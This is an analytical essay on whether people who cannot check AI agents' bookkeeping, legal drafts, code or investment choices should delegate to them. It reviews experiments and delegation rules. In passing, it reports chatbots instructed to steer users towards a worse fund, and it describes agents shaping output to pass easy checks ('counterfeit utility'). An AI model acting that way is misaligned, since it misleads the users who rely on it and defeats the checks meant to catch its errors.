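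Without advice, 64% of participants chose the better fund. The share rose to 87% with a chatbot instructed to promote that fund and fell to 34% with one instructed to promote the worse fund. Telling people that their bank provided the chatbot and might profit from their choice made no detectable difference. When the researchers asked the underlying model to pick the better fund, it did so 99% of the time, so the bad advice came from its instructions rather than a lack of ability.

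Pensions are less clear-cut because the right amount of risk depends on the person. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 400 South Korean employees divide a hypothetical pension among eleven products. They then showed each employee one of two recommended portfolios, one much riskier than the other. Different OpenAI models had produced the two portfolios from identical information in spring 2024. 81% of participants changed their allocation, and about 37% of the difference between the two recommendations showed up in their final portfolios. The riskier advice led people to take more risk, with no detectable difference in return for the risk taken. Adding a short explanation did not detectably change how closely people followed the advice.

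People also seem to judge financial advisers by things other than the quality of their advice. In the laboratory study *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025), participants made better decisions with an AI adviser tailored to them than with a generic one, but could not tell the two apart. They trusted an extroverted adviser more than a conscientious one that gave better advice. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), a field experiment with a large European savings bank, customers were more likely to follow AI advice when a human banker had the final say over it.

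The quality of advice depends partly on the question, and a person who asks a poor question doesn't see the answer a better one would have produced. *AI Financial Advice* simulated what would happen if a representative sample of people followed GPT-5.2's answers to their own prompts. Most would move towards standard recommendations, such as diversified funds and larger savings. But Blumberg (2026), in *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice*, notes that prompts from women and from people with less financial knowledge led to advice that left them with less wealth.

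Some evidence suggests that AI helps people act. Holz, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2026), in *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI*, gave 645 Texas households a website about appealing their property tax and gave half of them a chatbot as well. The chatbot raised the share who appealed without a human agent from 41.4% to 50.5%, with smaller gains among less advantaged households. These figures don't measure the quality of the appeals.

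All of these studies concern advice, and the participants made the final choice themselves. None tested whether laypeople could find the mistakes of an agent that kept their books or traded with their savings. There is little evidence on that question, so the case for expecting laypeople to miss such mistakes rests mostly on how the mistakes work.

### Why returns are a poor check on investments

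The owner might hope to judge an investing agent by its results. Suppose an agent trails a cheap index fund by 2 percentage points a year on average, and the yearly gap varies around that average with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the years are independent and the gaps follow a bell curve, their sum after n years averages −2n, with a standard deviation of 10√n. The chance that the agent is nevertheless ahead is

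P(ahead) = N(−2n ÷ 10√n) = N(−0.2√n)

where N(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. This comes to 42% after one year, 33% after five and 26% after ten. An owner who judged this agent by whether it had beaten the index would be fooled a third of the time after five years.

Showing that a good agent is good takes even longer. Suppose another agent's true average gain over the index is 2 points a year. Its average gap over n years has a standard error of 10/√n, and a common test for ruling out luck requires the gap to be at least twice that. Setting 2 = 2 × 10/√n gives n = 100 years. With half the variation, it would still take 25 years. Daily figures would not shorten this, because they only divide the same gain and variation into smaller pieces.

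Success stories are no better as evidence. If 1,000 people use agents with no skill, and each agent has an even chance of beating the index in any year, about 31 of the agents will beat it five years in a row.

The fund experiment shows how a good outcome can follow a bad decision. In each of six periods, the index had a 70% chance of rising by 30% and otherwise fell by 10%. Someone who invested 100 units each time in the worse fund would still have made money more than three times out of four. They could not have judged the fees from their profit, but they could have compared the fees before investing.

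### Limits on agents, and who pays for mistakes

Some payments and trades cannot be undone, so a useful check has to come before the agent acts. On 3 July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's financial regulator, published a framework for such checks with a group of banks and technology firms, called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime. Liebau (2026) explains in *When should we let an autonomous AI agent do the work?* that the framework is meant to verify and record what an agent proposes to do before it does it. The framework relies on mandates with explicit limits.

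The shop owner could understand and set such limits herself. For example, she could allow payments only to existing suppliers and only up to $500. That would stop a $5,000 transfer to a stranger, but the agent could still record loan repayments as interest or buy a poor investment within its budget.

Tax authorities have mainly warned users. RealClearMarkets reports that the IRS tells people not to depend on AI for answers to complicated tax questions and to check any figures it gives them. The owner can hardly check the figures if she used the agent because she could not do the calculations. But she remains accountable for every item on her return, even if a paid preparer signs it, so she owes the missing $2,880 whoever made the entry. American law sometimes excuses people from penalties, though not from the tax itself, if they relied in good faith on a competent professional. Courts have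 generally not extended this to people who blamed their tax software, which suggests that they would not excuse people who blame an agent either.

Liability for an unwanted trade is less clear and depends on who runs the agent. If the owner gives her own agent the login to her brokerage account, the broker will normally treat its orders as hers. She bears the loss and then has to recover it from the agent's supplier, if the contract lets her. If the broker supplies the agent and it recommends or makes the trade, the broker's duties to its customers may apply, and she has a stronger claim. In either case, she has to notice the trade and recognise that it was wrong before she can complain.

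## The argument that people who cannot check gain the most

A shop owner who cannot check an agent's bookkeeping could hire an accountant instead, if she can afford one. Many people can't, and some writers think it would be wrong to keep AI from them just because they cannot check its work. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI improves results most for people with little skill in a task.
2. Those people are also the least able to check what it produces.
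3. Their alternative is often no help at all, not a professional.
4. So a rule that lets people delegate only what they can check withholds AI where it would do the most good.

Several sources make parts of this argument. The Colorado Legal Technology Advisory Committee's *Outline of Issues* (2026), a working document on people without lawyers, warns that those who most need AI for legal help are "least likely to be able to satisfy demanding access conditions". Markovich's *Scaling Justice* (2026) calls for comparing AI with realistic alternatives, "especially when the alternative is no help at all". On small business, Bailey's *Who Benefits From AI?* (2026) describes the hope that agents could act as a team of experts "for people who could never afford one". The same reasoning would also apply to a patient who lives hours from the nearest doctor.

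Markovich also quotes Demetrios Karis, a university instructor in design, who compares keeping AI from people without lawyers to "withholding life-saving medicine because it has potential side effects". But patients cannot check medicines either, which is why regulators require trials and doctors decide who should take what. The comparison therefore supports having someone competent do the checking rather than going without a check.

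### Do the least skilled gain the most?

In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (2024), later published in *Management Science*, Caplin, Deming and colleagues tested the first premise on a task that anyone can attempt. They asked 732 people to look at 160 photographs of faces and judge how likely each person was to be over 21. For half of the photographs, 493 of the participants also saw an AI's estimate. The researchers told them that the AI was better than the average person but worse than the best. People working alone were right 65.5% of the time, and seeing the AI's estimates raised this by 6.9 percentage points.

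Less accurate people gained more. So did people who were well calibrated, meaning that their confidence matched their accuracy (if they were 75% sure on average, they were right about 75% of the time). The published coefficients imply these gains, in percentage points, for people one standard deviation above or below the average on each trait:

| | Well calibrated | Poorly calibrated |
|---|---|---|
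| Less accurate alone | 9.7 | 7.0 |
| More accurate alone | 5.4 | 2.7 |

People who were bad at the task and knew it therefore gained the most. They could not have checked the AI's estimates, but they did not need to. Of the participants with AI, 68% did worse than they would have done by copying all its answers. Most of them were worse at the task than the AI, and using their own judgment meant overruling it.

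This is about as favourable a case as the argument could have. It depends on participants knowing how the AI compared with people and risking no more than a $5 bonus, both of which the researchers arranged. The shop owner has neither advantage when an agent builds her booking site.

In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) looked for the same pattern among 227 radiologists, using the collection of X-ray readings from which Huang and colleagues took their illustration. Again, less accurate radiologists tended to gain more, as did better calibrated ones. But the AI raised average accuracy only from 90.1% to 90.6%.

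Studies of paid work mostly support the first premise. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) review the earlier ones in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed 5,172 customer-support agents and found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems they resolved per hour by 15% on average, and by 30% or more for novices and less skilled agents. Noy and Zhang gave ChatGPT to some of 444 professionals doing writing tasks, and the weaker writers improved most. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz found a similar pattern in legal work.

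These studies compare weaker and stronger people within one line of work. A new support agent knows less than a veteran but more than a layperson. Cruces and colleagues therefore recruited 1,174 Argentine adults with different amounts of education and asked them to diagnose a problem at an invented company and write a reply to their boss. The more educated group did better by 0.55 standard deviations without AI and by 0.14 with it. The materials contained everything needed for the reply, though, so participants could at least compare the AI's answer with them.

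*GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, reports the closest test of people working outside their expertise. In spring 2024, they gave management consultants three data-science tasks that ChatGPT would get wrong on its own. Consultants with ChatGPT scored 49, 20 and 18 percentage points higher on the tasks than those with only ordinary web resources. Consultants with the least coding experience gained most on two of the tasks. On the coding task, the consultants with ChatGPT scored close to professional data scientists.

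However, the coding score measured the share of steps a person got right. Of the 167 people who submitted that task with ChatGPT, only five got every step right, though nobody without ChatGPT did. Getting nine steps out of ten right may be useless to someone who has to rely on the final number.

A related doubt is that studies relying on customers' ratings may overstate how much AI helps weaker workers, particularly where customers can't judge the work. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba in which some human customer-service agents got an AI assistant that drafted diagnoses and solutions. The weakest agents improved most in their customers' ratings, while the top fifth got worse. But on average the assistant made no detectable difference to whether customers came back with the same problem within three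 days. The service improved in ways that customers noticed immediately, but apparently not in how well it fixed their problems.

### Where weaker performers did worse

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, describes a five-month experiment with 640 entrepreneurs in Kenya, some of whom received an AI business adviser built on GPT-4. The researchers detected no average effect on revenue and profits. But according to the journal version, the adviser made people whose businesses were already struggling do nearly 10% worse, while the strongest performers may have gained more than 15%.

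The two groups differed in which advice they followed, though apparently not in what they asked or what advice they received. Suppose the adviser suggests advertising, adding a product and cutting prices. Each could be right for some business. An owner who knows her costs will see that she can't afford the price cut, but another may try it because it is the easiest of the three.

One difference between this trial and the studies in which weaker people gained is that, in those studies, someone who knew the field oversaw the work. A company that gives its support staff an assistant has chosen it for problems the company understands, and customers complain quickly if an answer fails. In the experiments, researchers picked tasks for which they knew what a good answer looked like, and they graded the results. In Kenya, nobody reviewed the advice for the particular business before the owner spent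 money on it.

The trials also differed in how much the user had to judge. A support agent gets a draft reply to the problem on the screen and can often just send it. In the photograph experiment, copying the AI was a good strategy for most people because the AI gave one answer each time. The Kenyan owners had to choose among suggestions, so they could not simply copy the AI.

The Kenyan results point more towards judgment as the explanation, since the advice was much the same for both groups. But no one has varied the two features separately, so it is hard to say how much each contributes.

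An experiment at IG, a British financial technology company, comes closest to testing this argument. *The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) compared the company's web writers with its marketing specialists and technology specialists. Everyone first outlined an article, which required little judgment, and then wrote it, which required a lot. With AI, both groups of specialists matched the writers on the outline, but only the marketing specialists matched them on the article.

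Candelon and Bojinov (2026) explain in *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'* that the technology specialists often made the AI's draft worse when they edited it. They cut the selling language and the lines asking readers to do something. One data scientist admitted, "I added random stuff to make it more 'marketing.'" Like the people who overruled the AI about the photographs, the specialists might have done better to accept what it gave them.

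Anand and Idan (2026) challenge the first premise more directly in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*. They had 179 students teach themselves about language models for three days, with or without ChatGPT. Skill at questioning the AI and at filtering and verifying its answers predicted who gained from it, but grades and prior knowledge did not. Students who lacked this skill gained little or did worse. The students rated their own skill beforehand, which is a weak measure. But if the finding holds up, the ability to check is part of what produces the gain, and the first two premises are in tension.

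Even if the first premise holds now, better AI could make it false. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that inequality between workers can fall and then rise as the technology improves. For example, suppose a person's output is the sum of their drafting and judging scores. Ann scores 2 and 9, and Ben scores 6 and 6, so Ben leads 12 to 11. An AI that drafts at level 3 helps only Ann and makes them equal. An AI that drafts at level 8 helps both but puts Ann ahead, 17 to 14, because they now differ only in judging, and she is better at it. If judging AI output is the task left to people, experts will eventually gain more than laypeople.

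### How often the alternative is nothing

The second premise is mostly sound. The BCG Henderson Institute, the consulting firm's research arm, concedes that people in the position of its consultants may lack the knowledge to check their work and may not know when the tool is wrong. Colorado's committee adds that people least able to detect a mistake are probably also least able to fix it.

The best figures for the third premise concern lawyers. The Legal Services Corporation (LSC) distributes federal money for civil legal aid in the United States. It reports in its *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* that low-income Americans get inadequate help or none with 92% of their civil legal problems. The organisations it funds turn away 49% of eligible applicants, or 1.8 million people a year, and only 29% of the people they help get a lawyer for the whole case. LSC has a reason to stress the need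 because it is asking for money, and "inadequate" is open to interpretation, but even its count of people turned away is very large.

Money is a large part of the reason. In a survey of about 5,000 adults for LSC's *The Justice Gap Report* (2022), 53% of low-income Americans doubted they could find a lawyer they could afford. The problem also affects people who are sued. According to Stanford HAI's *Harnessing AI to Improve Access to Justice in Civil Courts* (2025), at least one side has no lawyer in 75% of the 20 million civil cases Americans file each year, and many defendants never turn up, so the court rules against them by default.

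The premise is weaker for the work of accountants and programmers. Someone with a simple tax return can use tax software, and people with modest incomes can get free help from IRS-sponsored volunteers. The shop owner who cannot pay a programmer can still subscribe to a ready-made booking service, whose supplier employs people to protect the customer records. She should compare the agent's site with that service, which may look less like what she wanted but is probably safer.

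People with "no help" also tend to seek advice elsewhere, such as from a cousin or a forum, and Markovich points out that this advice is often wrong too.

### When a 70% chance of correct help beats none

The value of unreliable help depends on what would have happened without it. Each invented case below compares the result of acting on AI help with that of having no help. The units differ between rows.

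| Case | Gain if the help is right | Loss if it is wrong | Value if it is right 70% of the time | Reliability needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant who would otherwise not answer an eviction suit | 100 | 0 | 70 | Any |
| Customer suing to recover a $300 deposit, with a $50 fee | 300 | 50 | 195 | 14% |
| Patient changing the dose of a blood thinner | 10 | 200 | −53 | 95% |

The tenant loses by default if she does nothing, so a bad answer to the court leaves her roughly where she was. The customer risks only the fee. She should probably use the AI even if she could afford a lawyer, since a lawyer who wins 95% of such cases would charge $500, which is more than the deposit. The patient would be much better off with no help than with help that is right 70% of the time, and he could call a pharmacist anyway.

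Colorado's committee also warns that AI errors can leave people "worse off than if they had filed nothing at all". A person who sues too early with a badly argued claim may lose a case that she could have won later, because courts usually don't let people bring the same claim twice.

So the third premise matters a great deal, but knowing that a person has no professional to consult isn't enough to decide whether they should rely on the answer. The tenant and the patient differ in whether they should, even though they may be equally poor and equally unable to check it.

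### Rare losses, and losses to other people

**Average gains can hide rare, large losses.** Suppose 99 out of 100 people gain 10 units each from AI help and the other loses 2,000. The average is a loss of about 10 per person. But a trial with 100 participants would have a 37% chance of including nobody with the large loss, and would then show an average gain of 10. Most of the experiments could not have found such losses, because participants lose only a few marks or a small bonus for a bad answer.

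A defender can reply that AI is becoming more reliable. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) studies people who rely blindly on an AI that is good on average but bad in some areas. They lose less from being unable to spot the bad areas as the AI becomes more reliable. In the example, if only one person in 1,000 suffers the large loss, the average result becomes a gain of 8. This is a good reply as long as the size of the loss stays the same, but the loss may grow if people respond to better AI by trusting it with their savings instead of their shopping lists. A rarer loss is also harder to detect, since a trial with 100 participants would now miss it nine times out of ten.

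Another objection is that the argument covers only what the user gains and leaves out harm to other people. A faulty website can expose its customers' data, and a hopeless lawsuit costs the other party money. According to Lawyers Weekly's *When legal information becomes false confidence*, a party who did nothing wrong may win and still be substantially out of pocket.

Some of these costs don't count against the argument. An employer who illegally fired a worker has no right to avoid a lawsuit just because the worker could not afford a lawyer. People without any help also impose costs on courts, and did so long before AI. But the user's lack of alternatives does not justify a loss to a stranger who did nothing wrong. If the owner cannot afford a programmer, she has a reason to risk her own takings, but her customers have little reason to accept the risk of having their addresses exposed.

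### Whether people know how little they know

The people who gained most in the photograph experiment knew they were bad at the task. But 79.5% of people working alone were overconfident, and those with low ability tended to be among the worst calibrated. Caplin and colleagues estimate that AI narrowed the spread in accuracy between participants by 34%, and would have narrowed it by 61% if everyone had been perfectly calibrated.

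Using AI does not seem to correct this. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a study by Fernandes and colleagues in which AI improved people's scores by about 3 points, but they overestimated their performance by about 4. In the study by Wiles and colleagues, the consultants who had trained and worked with ChatGPT were worse than the control group at predicting which problems it could solve.

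Under this objection, the gains are smaller but do not disappear. In the photograph experiment, less accurate people with poor calibration still gained about 7 points, more than accurate people did, whether well or poorly calibrated. Overconfident people lost out mainly by ignoring the AI when it was right, and underconfident people by following it when it was wrong, so overconfidence does not always make people trust AI too much. The owner who knows she can't read code is unlikely to overrule the agent's code. She is more likely to overestimate the agent, but simply telling her to be more suspicious also has a drawback. In the model by Huang and colleagues, workers who underestimate the AI avoid some harmful delegation but give up some of the benefits.

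### Whether relying on AI keeps people from learning to check

People who delegate could become dependent on help if they never learn to check the work. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study of 52 programmers done through a research programme at the AI company Anthropic. The programmers had to complete two tasks with a code library new to them, and half could use an AI assistant capable of writing the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on the library's concepts, reading code and finding errors.

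The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, and the AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks. Anthropic reports that the gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill most needed to check an agent's code.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Those who handed over all the work finished in about 19.5 minutes and scored 39%. Those who had the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood took 24 minutes and scored 86%. People who asked only about concepts scored 65%. Shen and Tamkin divided the AI users into six groups, so each group is very small. Participants also chose their own approach, so the better learners might have done well anyway.

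Other studies had similar results, with some exceptions. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) found that only 48% of students who had used ChatGPT could accurately recall a line of the code they had just submitted, compared with 85% of those who had worked without it. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) describes a three-month experiment with 133 patent lawyers, in which AI improved juniors' drafting more than seniors', but juniors showed no average gain on a later task without it. In Argentina, by contrast, Cruces and colleagues found that people who had used AI did no worse afterwards than those who hadn't, and the less educated did slightly better. The benefit was considerably larger for people who had also put sustained effort into the task themselves.

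Whether this counts against delegating depends on what the person would otherwise have learned. The shop owner was never going to learn programming, so she loses no skill by having an agent build her site. The consultants who used ChatGPT did not learn any data science, but their colleagues learned no more from about three hours with ordinary web resources. A trainee accountant may gain as much from the agent as the shop owner does, but she gives up the practice that would have taught her to catch its mistakes, which her future clients will need her to do.

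### What survives

The premises do not support the conclusion as it stands. People with little skill often gain the most when the AI gives them a single usable answer, but they do not reliably gain the most when they have to choose among its suggestions. We also cannot judge how harmful a mistake would be from knowing that someone has no professional to turn to.

A narrower claim holds up well. A person who cannot check an AI's work can still be right to rely on it if a wrong answer would leave everyone about as well off as no answer, or if they have good evidence that the AI is reliable enough for the stakes. The tenant facing eviction meets the first condition, even with a fairly mediocre AI. The shop owner's booking site does not, because it puts her customers at risk and she could use a ready-made service instead.

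The argument also assumes that the rule requires the user to check the work herself. A rule that let someone else check it would not exclude the tenant, provided the check was free and arrived before her deadline to answer the court.

A duty to check is also not the only thing that keeps AI from the people this argument is about. Bailey cites US census data showing that 77% of adults in households earning at least $150,000 had used AI in the previous two months, compared with 42% in households earning under $25,000. In a survey of users of Anthropic's Claude, many low-wage workers reported large gains, often because AI let them take on tasks that had been out of reach. But the people with the fewest alternatives are still the least likely to use AI at all, and relaxing the duty to check would do little for someone who has never tried it.

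## Proposals to let the cost of checking decide what is delegated

The best-known rule for deciding what to hand to an AI is a flowchart that the lawyer Aleksandr Tiulkanov drew in early 2023 for people wondering whether to use ChatGPT. Capilano University's *AI inaccuracy* reproduces its wording. Users first ask whether it matters if the output is true. If it doesn't, ChatGPT is safe to use. If it does, they ask whether they have the expertise to verify the output. The tenant facing eviction would have to stop here, because using ChatGPT without that expertise is "unsafe". Users who have the expertise must also be able and willing to take full responsibility for errors they miss, and they must then check every word and sentence.

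UNESCO later reproduced the chart. The University of Regensburg's *The responsible use of generative AI* still offers it as a starting point and extends it to other generative AI systems.

### Rules that require expertise

Glyph (2025), in *The Futzing Fraction*, is even stricter, requiring that a human be able to do the whole of any consequential task without the AI. Anthropic's online course *AI Fluency* forbids nothing, but it teaches that effective delegation "requires both domain expertise and an understanding of AI capabilities". A layperson who took that sentence seriously would delegate very little. Dakan and Feller (2025) repeat it in *The 4Ds*, their one-page summary of the lesson. LeadDev's *When you should delegate to AI (and when you shouldn’t)* (2026) advises software engineers to delegate only work that is verifiable, low-risk, boring and easy to define as done.

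These rules take seconds to apply, and they protect people who would otherwise trust fluent nonsense. They suit anyone with a good alternative to delegating, which the tenant lacks. An engineer can do the task herself, and a student who can't judge ChatGPT's account of the French Revolution can read a textbook.

Purgathofer complained in February 2023 that the chart was dangerously simple, partly because "safe" takes no account of what OpenAI does with the data people type in. For delegated work, the chart also seems too strict. It leaves out the possibility that a friend or professional could do the checking, and it makes no distinction between a five-dollar error and one that loses someone their home. "True" is also an odd test for a program, because nobody can mark each of 8,000 lines of code true or false, and a programmer who tried might still overlook a missing database rule.

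One Useful Thing's *Management as AI superpower* describes a class at the University of Pennsylvania in which students had four days to create a start-up with AI agents. Most of the students were in an executive MBA programme, and few had ever coded. Most of their prototypes had a core feature that worked. Hardly any were finished products, so a hidden defect would probably have harmed nobody. A rule requiring the students to be able to read the code would have stopped the class and given very little protection.

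### Grids and formulas

Clifford, in *Agentics*, compares the time and expertise needed to write code with the time and expertise needed to confirm that it is correct.

| | Cheap to check | Expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to do | Either approach works | Take part in every step |
| Expensive to do | Delegate freely | The trap |

People fall into the trap because an agent might do in an hour what would take them days by hand. They keep trying until a result looks right, and by then they have skipped the work that would have taught them how to judge it. Clifford calls this "verification debt", because each unchecked feature makes later ones harder to check. The booking site belongs in this cell. Clifford's remedies include guiding the agent closely and having it build better tests, but the shop owner would not know what guidance to give or what to test.

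*Delegation*, a guide for biologists, sorts tasks in a grid by how hard they are to check and how serious an error would be. In its main example, a researcher has an AI write a script that searches a database for matches to 847 gene sequences. She can first test the script on ten sequences, including five whose matches she already knows. But she should choose the cut-off for what counts as a match herself, because judging that choice takes the same expertise as making it. The guide puts all such tasks under "do yourself". That is sensible advice for a biologist, but a layperson who cannot check such a task cannot do it either, and the grid does not help her choose between paying someone, giving up and accepting the risk of an error.

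Glyph offers a formula instead:

(W + I + C + E) ÷ (P × H)

According to Glyph, using AI saves time if (W + I + C + E) / (P × H) is below 1. W is the time it takes to write a request, I the time the AI takes to respond, C the time needed to check the result, and E the AI's price expressed as time. P is the chance that a result is good enough, and H is how long the person would take without AI. For a 45-minute job with five minutes each for writing and checking, one minute of waiting and a negligible price, the ratio is 0.49 if half the results are good enough and 1.22 if only a fifth are. Glyph warns that people underestimate C because they remember the one request that worked and forget the time they lost on the others.

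The formula fails for someone who could never do the job, because H is then infinite and the result is zero, which would mean delegating everything to any AI, however bad. The owner can fix this by setting H to the hours she would have to work to pay a programmer. P is harder to fix, because a layperson, unlike an expert, stops retrying once the result looks right, even if it isn't. For the agent whose sites appear to work 90% of the time but are sound only 60% of the time, discarding the visibly broken ones raises the share of sound sites only to 67%.

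One Useful Thing uses nearly the same quantities. It puts the average saving at three hours for a task that takes an expert seven hours, with an hour for checking and a 72% chance that the AI succeeds. This assumes the expert does the task herself whenever the AI fails. It also points out that expertise improves every part of the calculation, since experts give better instructions and spot mistakes faster.

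### Contract-first decomposition

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose that a person or agent delegate a task only if its outcome can be verified precisely, and otherwise split it into smaller parts that can be checked. They call this contract-first decomposition because the two sides agree on how to check the work before it begins. Much of their framework concerns markets in which agents hire other agents, but it also covers human users.

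The rule depends on two properties of a task. Verifiability is how difficult and costly it is to check the outcome. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote it, whereas open-ended research requires either a highly trusted agent or expensive oversight. Reversibility is how far someone can undo the effects. If a reversible part of the task goes wrong, the system may give it to another agent. If an important and irreversible part goes wrong, the system must stop or call in a human.

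Under this procedure, the person or system delegating a task splits it if the result is too subjective, costly or complex to verify. They split the parts further where needed, until each one can be verified with an available check, such as a formal proof or an automated test. The delegator then states what evidence they will accept, for example a signed log from an independent testing program. An agent that can't supply that evidence has to decline the job.

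Some parts of a task cannot be checked, no matter how finely the task is divided. Read strictly, the rule forbids delegating these parts, but the rest of the framework is more lenient. It reserves some parts for humans, and it lets a delegator who lacks the expertise have an auditing agent, a certified expert or a panel check the work. For matters of taste, such as a logo, a human says what they want and responds to drafts.

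To handle disputes, the framework also has the agent put down a deposit before starting. Its work counts as correct unless the delegator challenges it within a set period and puts down a matching deposit. This offers little protection against hidden defects, since the shop owner would not know there was anything to challenge. If the open database is discovered after the period ends, the agent's reputation suffers, but she may get no money back.

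Tomašev and colleagues say people should skip the whole procedure for short, predictable tasks with little at stake, because agreeing on evidence and then checking it can take more effort than the task is worth. Changing the shop's opening hours is such a task, so the owner should just ask for the change and look at the page.

### A tenant's reply to an eviction claim

Suppose a landlord sues to evict a tenant for not paying rent in February and March. The tenant has a few days to file a written answer. She paid for February but withheld March's rent because the heating was broken. She cannot tell whether an agent's draft of the answer is good overall, but she can check many of its parts.

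| Part of the answer | What she can compare it with | Can she check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for filing | The summons, or a call to the court clerk | Yes |
| Names, address and case number | The landlord's papers | Yes |
| Payment of February's rent | Her bank statement | Yes |
| Dates when the heating failed and she complained | Her photos and messages | Yes |
| Whether her state lets tenants withhold rent, and on what conditions | The court's guide for tenants | Partly |
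| Whether a judge would think the fault serious enough | Nothing she has | No |
| Whether the draft leaves out a better defence | Nothing she has | No |
| Whether the court received the answer | A stamped copy | Yes |

The agent can prepare most of the document, and the tenant might need an hour to check it. Contract-first decomposition would leave the two uncheckable questions to a human. Those questions may well decide the case, so the hard part remains, but a legal-aid lawyer with only fifteen minutes can spend them on the defences instead of on proofreading dates.

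Splitting the question of whether a defence is missing into still smaller questions helps up to a point. Some courts publish an answer form that lists the common defences, so the tenant can check whether each one describes her situation. But the form won't help her find a defence it leaves out, and she may misunderstand one that it lists.

If no lawyer is free before the deadline, a strict reading of the rule would require her to leave out the heating defence or file nothing. I think that would be a mistake. Courts often let people amend an answer, but reversing a judgment against someone who never replied is much harder, and a tenant may lose the right to use a defence she left out. The more reversible choice is therefore to file the agent's draft, once she has checked the facts, and keep looking for a lawyer.

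### Who judges the split?

The list above is useful only if it contains the right questions, and a layperson cannot easily tell whether it does. If the agent had left out the conditions for withholding rent, the tenant would have had one fewer item to check and felt more confident. *Reasoning-CV* (2025) describes the same problem in AI systems that verify claims by dividing them into parts. Some of these systems accept a claim only if every part is true, so a bad split can produce a wrong verdict even if the system judges each part perfectly.

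*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model and laypeople shared the questions the model was least confident about. The model divided each question into subtasks and answered those it was at least 80% sure of. Laypeople recruited online answered the rest, and the model combined the results. Accuracy was higher than for unaided people by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts, 18 points on very hard exam questions, and 10 points on factual searches.

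The method made no difference on any of the three sets of questions about deception. Xu and colleagues think the model split up the subject of the conversation and left out the question of whether one of the speakers was lying. Each set contributed only about 10 to 30 questions, so the sizes of the gains are uncertain. Participants were also answering questions, not checking an agent's finished work. But a layperson would have trouble noticing that a split left out the decisive question.

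This objection is weaker for common tasks, because many users can share the same split. A court can draw up one good form for thousands of tenants. In Virk and Liu's experiment with marketing and sales staff, most people caught the pricing error once the researchers listed the steps separately, which also suggests that a good list helps. For an unusual task there may be no such list, and having the agent write one brings back the problem of the mechanic who both diagnoses the fault and decides whether the repair is finished.

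### Parts that pass and a whole that fails

Suppose the draft says that the tenant stopped paying rent on 1 March and first complained about the heating on 4 March, and her bank statement and messages confirm both dates. Together, the dates show that she withheld the rent before telling the landlord about the fault, which could ruin her defence in a state that requires notice first. The staff-turnover model in the study by Ma and colleagues failed in a similar way, because each step was acceptable but the steps were circular when combined.

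Undetected errors also accumulate. If a task has ten parts and each has an independent 2% chance of containing an error that its check misses, the whole has an 18% chance of containing at least one. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) finds that dividing a claim helps verification when each part has its own evidence and a reliable verdict. Dividing it can make no difference or do harm when the verdicts are noisier or the evidence covers only the claim as a whole.

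Programmers deal with this by testing at several levels. Microsoft's *Only believe what you can validate* (2026) sets out a sequence of tests for AI-written code, starting with single parts, then how the parts interact, then the most important tasks from start to finish. The tenant could do something similar by putting every date in order and reading the story through, but she would have to know that the order matters. Data on employees who had actually left would have shown that the model was circular.

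A defender of contract-first decomposition can add a check of the combined result. This is a good reply when that result has a visible test. Otherwise, the final check may require the same expertise that splitting the task was meant to make unnecessary.

### Work shaped to fit the check

A rule that rewards checkable work can also change what people ask for. An agent that has to prove every part of the tenant's answer could drop the heating defence and submit an error-free account of her February payment. Catalini and colleagues call output "counterfeit utility" when it meets the measurable targets but isn't what people wanted.

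Easy checks can mislead even experts. Microsoft describes an agent that took five minutes to write more than 2,500 words explaining one of a customer's 150 old programs. The customer's experts scanned the first 10 to 20 lines, saw that the description of the data was right, and concluded that the rest probably was too. But facts that are easy for a person to verify are usually easy for the model to get right, so the accurate opening was little evidence that the difficult parts were correct.

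The remedy is to record what each check proves and keep the unchecked parts on the list. Microsoft recommends such a record for every check. It also recommends asking an expert to confirm or correct each extracted rule, rather than asking whether a long document looks right. In the tenant's case, the heating defence would stay in the answer with a note that nobody has confirmed it. She still won't know from the note whether the defence is sound, but she won't assume her case is strong because every check passed.

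### When the cost of checking is the wrong variable

A traveller who has an AI translate a menu can't check the translation, but doesn't need to if the worst outcome is a disappointing meal. People also use calculators for sums they would never check by hand, because the machines are so reliable. In both cases, the effort of checking has little bearing on whether to delegate.

Supporters of verification rules can reasonably answer that AI tends to be more reliable where its work is easier to verify. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. In a first test of open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading agents produced. If that gap is general, work that is harder to check is also more likely to be poor.

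But it is only a rough sign for a layperson, because the gap that Kapoor and colleagues describe depends on the task, and the owner's difficulty in checking also depends on the owner herself.

A better rule would use the agent's error rate, the stakes and the cost of checking together. If the user can discard faulty work at no cost, a check is worth buying when

chance of a fault × share of faults it catches × loss from a fault > cost of the check

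Suppose a check costs $200 and catches 90% of faults. If the agent has a 35% chance of building a faulty site and a fault would cost $6,000, the check prevents $1,890 in losses on average. If the chance of a fault falls to 1%, the check still costs $200 but prevents only $54 in losses, so it isn't worth buying.

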